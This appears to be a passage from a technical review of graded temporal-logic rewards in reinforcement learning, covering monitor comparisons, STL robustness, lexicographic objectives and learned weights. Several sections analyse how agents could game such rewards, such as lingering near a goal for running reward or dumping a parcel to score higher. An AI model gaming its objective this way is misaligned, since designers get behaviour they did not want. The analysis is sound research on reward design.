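| Cartpole | balance a pole and move the cart to a position | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain Car | get an underpowered car up a hill | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
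| Bipedal Walker | walk upright at a steady speed | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar Lander | land a spacecraft softly | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Taxi | pick up a passenger and drop them off | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Cliff Walking | reach a goal without falling off a cliff | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
| Frozen Lake | reach a goal without falling into the water | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Island Navigation | reach a goal without entering the water | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
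| Conveyor Belt | rescue a vase before it falls off a belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The graded monitor beats the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments. The exception is Frozen Lake, where it scores 59.0% against the Boolean monitor's 62.2%, although Adalat and Belardinelli conclude that the graded monitor consistently matches or outperforms the Boolean one. The graded monitor's rewards stabilised sooner in Frozen Lake, after an average of 29 episodes instead of 45, but the agent had settled on a worse policy. The hand-written reward scores highest in nine environments.

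Frozen Lake also shows how much the two monitors can differ for reasons other than grading. Both use Boolean labels there and the same list of formulas, yet their scores are more than three points apart. An advantage of one or two points in Conveyor Belt, Sokoban or Lunar Lander is therefore weak evidence for grading. (The printed specification for Frozen Lake also seems to contain a slip. It gives a weight of −10 to G ¬hole, which would charge the agent for every step on which it stays out of the water.)

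### How much of the gain comes from grading?

The gap is by far the largest on Acrobot, but the two Acrobot monitors differ in several ways. The graded monitor gives reaching the target height a weight of 50 instead of 10, and it has a second formula that rewards upward speed.

A lack of intermediate feedback alone also cannot explain why the Boolean monitor did so badly. The standard reward in Gymnasium, the library that supplies the environment, subtracts 1 per step until the arm reaches the target. The Boolean monitor applies the same penalty and adds 10 at the end. The two rewards carry almost the same information, but agents completed 99.1% of the task with the standard reward and 4.8% with the Boolean monitor.

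In Pendulum, the Boolean label for "upright" is true only if the cosine of the angle is exactly 1. A simulated pendulum almost never reaches that exact value, so the Boolean monitor has almost nothing to reward. A label that allowed a few degrees of error would have made the comparison fairer.

The graded monitor's 2.5-point lead over the hand-written reward in Mountain Car means less than it appears to, because the agents trained with either one mostly failed. Completion is measured by the car's final position, rescaled so that the far left of the track is 0% and the flag is 100%. The car starts near the bottom of a valley, at about 40% on this scale. The averages for all three rewards are close to 40%, which is what a car that never left the valley would score.

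In several environments, the completion measure uses the same labels as the graded reward. In Cartpole, for example, it is the average of *balanced* and *reach_goal*, the two labels in the graded specification. This should favour the graded monitor, but the hand-written reward scores eleven points higher.

Using the same labels for reward and completion also hides mistakes in the labels. The Cartpole goal label is the cart's position divided by the goal position, which is 2. Neither the main text nor the appendix caps this label, and the track extends to 2.4. As printed, the formula gives a cart that overshoots to 2.3 a label of 1.15, so it gets 15% more reward per step for its position than a cart at the goal. The completion measure would rise too, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake. The paper defines both labels and completion as lying between 0 and 1, so the implementation may well cap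 the label even though the formula doesn't.

### Getting paid for almost finishing

The monitor gives the agent the formula's running value as reward at every step, so the agent's return differs from the formula's value and depends on how long the episode lasts. The return can therefore rank two behaviours in the opposite order from the formula.

In Mountain Car, the reward at each step under the graded specification is 50 times the best position score so far plus 25 times the best speed score so far. The episode ends when the car touches the flag at 0.5. If the car climbs to 0.45 and rolls back into the valley, the register for F reach_goal stays at 0.97, so the agent keeps receiving at least 48.5 per step until time runs out. Over 100 remaining steps, that comes to at least 4,850 before discounting, while touching the flag earns at most 75, once. The formula has a higher value for the car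 that touches the flag, but the reward gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid the flag.

This is a calculation from the printed reward. The experiments don't show whether any agent behaved this way, because a car that climbed once and then rested in the valley would have a completion score of about 40%, the same as one that never climbed. Agents trained on the Acrobot reward, which has the same structure, still averaged 94.8%, so learners don't necessarily find an incentive to stop short.

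The problem comes from how the monitor assigns rewards. Rewarding only the increase in the register at each step would avoid it, because the undiscounted total would then equal the formula's final value however long the episode lasted.

Adalat and Belardinelli report one way graded labels misled their agents. In small grids, straight-line distance ignores obstacles, so it encourages the agent to explore dead ends near the goal. In Cliff Walking, the squares with the most reward were next to the ones that end the episode. The researchers went back to Boolean labels in most of the small grids. They say that the gap between the two monitors depends entirely on how well a designer can measure progress in a given environment.

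### Grading by margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) has its own graded semantics, which researchers have used in reinforcement learning since at least 2015. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the robot is within 1 metre of the door", and its temporal operators have time limits. For example, F_[0,10] means "at some point in the next ten time units".

The robustness of an inequality f ≥ 0 is the value of f. For "within 1 metre of the door", it is 1 minus the distance. Negation changes the sign, and the other operators take minima and maxima as in LTL[F], with "always" and "eventually" limited to their time windows. The formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if it is negative. The size of the robustness is a safety margin. If it is 0.3, the verdict can't change as long as every measured f changes by less than 0.3.

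Unlike discounting, robustness gives a higher score for satisfying a specification by a wider margin, not for satisfying it sooner. Under F_[0,10] (distance ≤ 1), which requires a robot to come within 1 metre of the door in the first 10 seconds, a robot that stops at the door scores 1 and one that stops 0.9 metres away scores 0.1. Two robots that get equally close score the same, even if one arrives after 2 seconds and the other after 10.

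The size of the margin also depends on the units. If a formula combines a distance in metres with an angle in degrees, the minimum compares 0.2 metres with 5 degrees as if they had the same unit. The designer has to rescale them, and the choice of scale determines which requirement the learner works on.

### Expected margin or probability of success

In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) compared training to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula with training to maximise expected robustness. They argued for robustness because it still helps when no policy can satisfy the formula. In that case every policy has probability 0, so a learner that maximises probability returns an arbitrary one, while a learner that maximises robustness gets as close to satisfying the formula as it can. They also proved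 that, for a restricted class of systems, the policy with the highest expected robustness also has the highest satisfaction probability. In two simulated navigation tasks, training on robustness gave better results on both measures when there were few training episodes.

Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) explained in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that neither goal suits ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning adds up rewards from single steps, but the robustness of "eventually" is a maximum over the whole episode. The best action also depends on the time left. If the agent is at x = 2 and has to reach x > 3, it must head straight there on the last step, but it can move away earlier on. They therefore replaced both goals with approximations that give a reward after every action, and proved bounds on the resulting loss in performance.

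The case for expected robustness doesn't hold for every system. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, decline to use it as a training goal because it can favour policies that do very well on a few runs and violate the specification on the rest. It lets an agent trade reliability for margin, much as discounting lets it trade reliability for speed. For example, suppose one policy always succeeds with a margin of 0.1, while another succeeds with a margin of 1.5 in 30% of runs and fails by 0.2 in the others. The second policy's expected robustness is 0.45 − 0.14 = 0.31, about three times as high, although it fails in 70% of runs.

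### When the minimum hides progress

Scoring "and" by its lowest-scoring requirement also causes trouble during training. When two requirements tie for the lowest score, the overall score doesn't change if the learner improves only one of them. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls this the shadowing problem.

They propose a replacement that is still positive exactly when all the requirements hold. When all the margins ρ₁, …, ρ_M are positive, it takes a weighted average of them, where the weight of ρ_i is

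exp( −ν · (ρ_i − ρ_min) / ρ_min ).

The smallest margin ρ_min has weight 1, and larger margins count for less. The constant ν controls how closely the result follows the minimum. With ν = 3, the value they used in their experiments, two requirements score as follows:

| Margins | Minimum | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 1.00 |

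As the second margin grows, the new score rises at first and then falls. An agent with margins of 1 and 10 could therefore raise its score by making the second one worse. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that any "and" must sometimes fall when a requirement improves if it has the right sign, is smooth enough for gradient methods, responds to progress on each requirement and meets a few other natural conditions.

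The scores were tested on a simulated robot that has to visit two nearby circles within every four-second window. One seemingly good solution would require the robot to move slightly faster than it can. The learner ran 25 times per setting, with different amounts of guidance towards the feasible solution. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution. The middle row shows results for an earlier score that replaces the minimum with arithmetic and geometric means.

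| Score for "and" | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| arithmetic and geometric means | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| new score | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The new score gives the learner more feedback along the way than the minimum does, so runs that reached a feasible solution got there 20–25% faster. Without guidance, though, the extra feedback also led the learner into the infeasible solution more often. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the score based on means did badly because it rewards partial improvements too much.

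### A reward machine with a soft boundary

Bozkurt and colleagues extend reward machines to signal temporal logic. In one example, a robot must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and then, whenever it leaves, return within one time unit. The machine starts a new clock each time the robot leaves, and the learner receives the list of running clocks along with the state of the environment.

To reward a larger margin, the method treats each measurement as slightly uncertain. If the noise can shift a reading by up to 0.5, a robot at 3.1 is inside the region with probability 0.6. The machine therefore divides the probability between the states "still inside" and "has left, clock running". The reward is a constant times the total probability on acceptable states. In the worked example, the robot at 3.1 gets 0.08, while a robot that has stayed well inside gets 0.1.

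Between 3.5 and 4.5, the robot is certain to be inside, so moving closer to the centre does not raise its score. Raw robustness, by contrast, keeps rising up to the centre. The designer can choose how much margin to reward and give all larger margins the same score.

The experiments tested the method on CartPole and four simulated robot arms and hands. The agent had to move to a position above 3, then below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required it to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit. The competing agents trained directly on robustness and had either a record of up to 500 past readings or a neural network with memory.

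Agents with the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 100% on the easier task, and the competitors kept up in only one of the five environments. The competitors did much worse on the harder task, while the agents with the reward machine still satisfied the specification always or almost always.

Bozkurt and colleagues also tested a version of their machine without the soft boundary, so that each measurement counted as either inside or outside. This version satisfied the specification about as often as the graded one, but generally with smaller margins, which grading is meant to increase. The improvement in how often agents satisfied the specification therefore seems to come from the machine's memory.

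Whether the larger margin is an improvement depends on what the designer wanted. The highest possible robustness on these tasks is 1.5, which requires the agent to reach 4.5, halfway between the target boundary at 3 and the safety limit at 6. But a designer who wrote "above 3" may have been equally happy with 3.2. The reported averages also count every negative robustness as 0, so they don't distinguish a near miss from a serious violation.

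### Does training for speed cost reliability?

Jackermeier and Abate train their system, DeepLTL, with the reward that discounts every step, and compare it with eventual discounting only through argument and a worked example. They explain how to train DeepLTL with eventual discounting but leave the experiment to future work, so we don't know how much reliability their agents gave up for speed.

Their experiments instead test whether one agent can follow formulas it has never seen. During training, the agent practises random sequences of the form "reach this while avoiding that", with a reward of 1 for finishing and −1 for touching something forbidden. Given a new formula, the system lists the sequences that would satisfy it and picks the one on which the agent estimates it will do best.

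On 16 test formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, and neither of two earlier systems beat its success rate on any of them. It was usually faster too. On one grid-world task, it needed 9.7 steps on average, against 15.3 and 29.5 for the other two systems. Some of its remaining failures may result from favouring speed over success, and others from imperfect learning. Training the same network with eventual discounting would help to separate these causes.

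Jackermeier and Abate report success rates and speed separately, which makes such trade-offs easier to spot. The average number of steps can still be misleading, because a system that succeeds only on the easy layouts will look fast. On one task, an earlier system averaged 17.8 steps, against 37.0 for DeepLTL, but it succeeded in 64% of runs, while DeepLTL succeeded in all of them.

### Has an agent gamed a graded formula?

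In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to region A and then to region B, where it had to stay. The agent earned 1 point per step for keeping the pole up, 2 per step once it had reached A, and 10 per step in B. In some of the ten training runs, the agent stayed in A, and its total score levelled off at about 800, compared with about 3,000 for agents that went on to B.

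They fixed this by adding a second reward machine that ends the episode when the agent is stuck. It detects this with an STL formula that becomes true if, at some point between steps 100 and 200, the cart begins a stretch of 300 steps on A's side of the track. With this addition, all ten runs eventually reached about 3,000.

The agent failed to maximise its score, since it would have earned more by doing the whole task, so this isn't quite gaming. Its rewards were also numbers set by hand, not the values of a graded formula. The infeasible solutions that Varnai and Dimarogonas found are also failures of optimisation, since their score is positive only if the robot satisfies the formula. In the parcel example, by contrast, the robot maximises F_0.9 d by dumping the parcel.

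These experiments provide little evidence about how often gaming happens, because researchers designed them mostly to measure how fast an agent learns and how often it satisfies the formula. Bozkurt and colleagues evaluate their agents by satisfaction and robustness, both of which come from the specification. If the specification leaves out something the designer cares about, neither measure will reflect it. Adalat and Belardinelli's completion measure is separate from the reward but often uses the same labels.

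Testing whether an agent games its score requires a second measure that shares no labels with the formula, and enough training to see whether that measure falls while the score is still rising. For the parcel robot, one could train agents on F_0.9 d and record how each parcel lands with a camera the learner cannot access.

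## Can grading be confined to ranking behaviours that already satisfy the formula?

A designer can keep the satisfaction probability and the graded value as separate scores, and use the graded value only to compare policies with the same satisfaction probability. This is usually called a lexicographic objective, because a dictionary orders words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

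Take the earlier choice between a policy that delivers at step 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise never delivers, and one that always delivers at step 6:

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | F_λ d, λ = 0.5 | F_λ d, λ = 0.9 | F_λ d, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at step 2 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| always at step 6 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

Ranking by graded value alone puts the gamble first unless λ is close enough to 1. The lexicographic objective ranks the certain delivery first for every λ, because it compares the probabilities of satisfying the formula first, and 1 is more than 0.8.

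The discount factor λ still affects the ranking of policies that always deliver. A policy that delivers at step 1 or step 10 with equal probability scores lower than one that always delivers at step 4 if λ = 0.9 (0.62 against 0.66), but higher if λ = 0.5 (0.25 against 0.06).

The order also corrects some of the other reversals. A robot that skips its brake check and collides in 5% of runs has satisfaction probability 0.95, so it ranks below the careful robot. A contradiction such as G p ∧ F ¬p is again detectable, because its best satisfaction probability is 0.

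### Learning with a strict order

In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) train agents on several formulas in order of importance. Omega-regular objectives are a class of conditions on infinite traces that includes everything LTL can express. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying the first formula, then the probability of satisfying the second among the policies that are best for the first, and so on. Each formula is Boolean, so a designer who wants promptness would have to write it as a deadline, such as "delivered by step 3".

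One of their examples is a robot on a small grid whose moves carry it one or two squares, each with probability 1/2, where there is room. It should patrol either of two pairs of fields forever, never enter a dangerous field, and eventually visit a charger. The learned policies satisfied the three formulas with these probabilities:

| Order of priority | Patrol | Avoid danger | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
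| patrol, danger, charger | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| danger, patrol, charger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot heads for the charger only after it has entered a dangerous field, because going earlier would put the second priority at risk.

Standard learners maximise a single reward, so Hahn and colleagues turn the order of the formulas into weights. Let p_min be the smallest non-zero difference between two policies in the probability of satisfying any one of the formulas, counting only policies that depend on the current state. If the last formula has weight 1, each earlier formula needs at least 1 + 1/p_min times the weight of the next. With three formulas and p_min = 0.1, the weights are 121, 11 and 1. Losing 0.1 on the first formula then lowers the weighted total by 12.1, while the other two together can add at most 12.

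However, p_min depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. In the experiments, the researchers tuned the settings by hand, and the ratio between successive weights was 10 by default and 20 in some cases. The agents still learned the right policies on the robot grids, and no case study took longer than four minutes.

If the ratio is too small, a gain in the lower layer can outweigh a loss in the upper one. Suppose we use the same method for the parcel robot, with weight 10 on F d and weight 1 on F_0.9 d. A policy that delivers at step 2 with probability 0.99 then scores 9.9 + 0.80 = 10.70, and one that always delivers at step 6 scores 10 + 0.53 = 10.53. The certain delivery scores higher only if the weight on F d exceeds 27.

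Comparing the layers one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. A learner can only estimate the probabilities, and even the slightest error in the first layer's estimate would outweigh every real difference in later layers.

### What a strict order costs

A strict order rules out compromises that the designer might prefer. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two biased coins, which land heads with probability 1/12 and 1/4. The agent can flip both coins up to four times, or simply set both to heads. The first coin should never show heads and the second should show heads at least once. The probabilities follow from the set-up:

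| Choice | First coin never heads | Second coin heads at least once |
|---|---|---|
| no flips | 1 | 0 |
| one flip | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| two flips | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| four flips | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| set both to heads | 0 | 1 |

The agent doesn't flip at all if the first coin has priority, and it sets both coins to heads if the second does. Neither order selects any of the rows in between. With a weighted sum, one flip is better than none when the first coin has less than three quarters of the weight, and with equal weights the agent flips four times.

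*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the assumption behind such orders, that an infinitesimal gain on the first objective is worth more than a large gain on the second. A robot that is certain to deliver after a million steps therefore ranks above one that delivers at step 2 with probability 0.999999.

A designer could allow some slack, for example by letting the graded value decide among all policies within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. That readmits the 99% gamble. It also admits a 99% gamble that saves only one step, because the slack limits how much reliability the robot may give up without requiring a minimum gain in speed.

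Putting the Boolean formula first also brings back the learning problem that discounting solved. No number of samples fixed in advance can rule out a tiny chance of leaving the safe states at each step, which would lower the satisfaction probability of G safe from 1 to 0. Allowing some slack in that probability doesn't help, because the drop is so large.

### Requiring a minimum quality

The designer can also set a minimum for the graded value itself. Almagor and Kupferman show how to maximise the expected value of an LTL[F] formula over controllers that score at least t with probability 1. Their algorithm builds an automaton that accepts the traces scoring at least t and finds the states from which the controller can produce such a trace with probability 1. It deletes every action that might lead out of those states, then maximises the expected value using the remaining actions.

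The minimum leaves the complexity class unchanged, but it can lower the expected value. For the server with four messages, encoding none, two or all of them gives the same expected value when noise has probability 1/4. When noise has probability 0.1, encoding more messages raises the guarantee but lowers the expected value, from 0.90 with none encoded to 0.825 with two and 0.75 with all four.

For the parcel robot, any positive minimum on F_0.9 d excludes the 80% gamble, which scores 0 in one run out of five. A minimum of 0.5 is equivalent to a deadline at step 6, which the certain delivery just meets. With a minimum of 0.6, neither policy qualifies. If there are no others, the algorithm returns no controller and the designer has to lower the minimum t. A lexicographic objective still yields a controller in such cases, because it requires only the highest achievable probability.

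Almagor and Kupferman remark that their method also works when the hard requirement and the quality to maximise come from different formulas. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) similarly considers only policies that satisfy a temporal-logic formula with probability 1, and among these minimises several costs in order of priority. Each cost is either a total over the whole path or the highest cost of any single step. For example, a parcel robot could minimise its travel time first and its hardest jolt second.

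### When waiting longer always helps

Even among behaviours that satisfy the formula, the quality measure may favour those that do less of what the formula requires. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study agents that maximise a long-run average reward among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. In one example, the agent has to visit a state infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 per step only while it stays elsewhere, like a guard who must keep checking a gate but is paid only for other work.

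A guard who works for a fixed number of steps k between checks can earn an average of k/(k + 2), which is 0.9 for k = 18 and 0.99 for k = 198. Longer intervals always earn more, so no policy with finite memory is optimal. The optimal policy makes each interval longer than the last. It earns an average of 1 and still satisfies G F check, but the guard checks the gate less and less often, so the behaviour scores 0 under the discounted formula G F_λ check.

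The learning method of Kazemi and colleagues finds a policy that is only nearly optimal. At each step, the method triggers a check with a small probability β. The agent then receives a penalty at every step until it makes progress on the formula. A smaller β brings the average reward closer to the optimum and makes the checks rarer, so choosing β is again a decision about timing that the Boolean formula left open.

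Their guarantee covers environments in which the agent can always return to any state, and formulas that no finite stretch of bad behaviour can violate. Under these conditions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1. The conditions exclude both the choice between 80% and certainty and the parcel that breaks permanently.

Almagor, Kupferman and Velner make the Boolean layer stricter still in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (2016). The system must satisfy the formula on every input sequence, including those with probability 0, and among such systems they look for the one with the lowest expected average cost. One application is designing a chip that works correctly while switching as few signals as possible to save power. They keep this layer Boolean because quantitative synthesis is normally meant to rank systems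 that all satisfy a Boolean specification.

In the main example, the system can wait in a state that costs 1 per step, but waiting forever violates the formula. It can satisfy the formula by reaching a good state infinitely often, and each try succeeds with probability 1/2. It can also take a safe route that always satisfies the formula but costs 10 per step from then on.

Repeated tries would succeed infinitely often with probability 1. But on some input sequences every try fails, so the system must be able to give up and take the safe route. With finite memory, it can tolerate only a bounded number of failures in a row. Eventually that many occur in a row, and the average cost is 10.

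A system with unlimited memory might give up at the tenth failure in a row before its first success, and raise that limit by one after each success. Its chance of ever giving up is about 0.2%. If it also waits longer and longer between tries, its expected cost is about 1.02. More patience can bring the cost arbitrarily close to 1, but no system reaches 1, so none is optimal. If the formula only had to hold with probability 1, the system would never need to give up and could reach a cost of 1.

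### What passes the Boolean test

None of these designs fixes the parcel formula. All three deliveries satisfy F d, so the lexicographic objective ranks them by F_0.9 d, which puts the dumped parcel first. Requiring a score of at least 0.5 excludes the slow upright delivery but keeps the dump. If the cost is the number of steps, the dump satisfies the hard constraint at the lowest cost. The system that locks its door to requests also passes the Boolean test and keeps its top score.

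The Boolean layer can undo a repair in the graded layer. The formula that gave half credit to a parcel on its side scores 0.45 for dumping the parcel at step 1 with certainty, and 0.80 for a 99% chance of delivering it upright at step 2. If the ranking first compares the probability of satisfying F d, dumping ranks higher, by 1 to 0.99, and the half credit has no effect.

To give uprightness absolute priority, the designer has to put it into the first layer, as F (d ∧ u), which again requires a sensor for it. A dump and a missing parcel then both fail the first layer, but the half-credit formula in the second layer can still rank the dump higher.

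### Learning the weights from comparisons

The graded layer needs numbers, and most designers have no obvious source for them. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, learn them from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. They use weighted signal temporal logic (STL), which multiplies STL margins by positive weights before taking the minimum or maximum.

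Suppose a car must keep its distance from a pedestrian and stay below the speed limit, and the formula joins the two requirements with "and". These invented drives show what the weights do:

| Drive | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | −0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The weights can reverse the order of A and B, which both obey the rules, but they can't lift C, which breaks them, above either, because the weights are positive and so never change a score's sign. Every trajectory that satisfies the formula therefore ranks above every one that violates it, whatever weights the learner finds. A violation makes the score negative whether it comes early or late, whereas the safety veto in Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors let agents keep the reward they had already collected.

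In a pilot study, eight people compared simulated drives that all obeyed the traffic rules, at a stop sign and at a pedestrian crossing. The learned weights captured their preferences about as well as existing methods did, but those methods, unlike the weighted formulas, usually led to unsafe selections. The safety result follows from the signs of the scores, so it doesn't depend on the sample. Eight people are too few to tell how well such weights capture drivers' preferences in general.

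The 2023 method searched for weights by random sampling or by gradient steps, either of which can miss the best ones. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, find weights that put as many pairs of behaviours as possible in the right order. The search is hard because weights in nested formulas multiply one another. Their method first removes the parts of the formula whose sign means they can't affect the result, then takes logarithms to turn the products into sums, so that a standard solver can handle the problem.

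Their method also learns from rankings and demonstrations. In robot navigation tests, small changes in the stated preferences changed the robot's path accordingly. On real Formula 1 data, the weights showed which factors mattered over the course of a race. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) continues this work. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead learns an automaton that represents preferences among whole formulas.

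Weighted STL also attaches a weight to each time step, so comparisons could determine how an event loses value with delay. If the weights of "eventually" fall by a factor of 0.9 per step, they act as a discount factor, but the logic doesn't require them to fall. Suppose people watch the three parcel deliveries and rank P above S and S above D, while the formula mentions only the delivery sensor, which comes on for a single step. The learner can match every comparison by giving step 2 the highest weight, step 10 a lower one and step 1 the lowest. It has then learned to score deliveries at step 1 poorly, and it will give the highest score to a parcel dumped at step 2.

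If the designer requires the weights to fall with time, no weights can rank P above D. This failure to fit the data suggests that people are responding to something the formula leaves out.

Comparisons between trajectories also fix only the order of the scores, but the best policy in a random environment depends on their size. Karagulle and colleagues prove that multiplying all the outermost weights by the same positive number changes none of the comparisons. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 fit a ranking of three drives as well as scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 do, but they lead to different choices about risk. To learn how much risk is acceptable, the designer would have to ask about gambles, for example whether someone prefers a certain delivery at step 6 or an 80% chance of one at step 2. If the person chooses the certain delivery and their preferences fit F_λ d, their λ must be above about 0.946.
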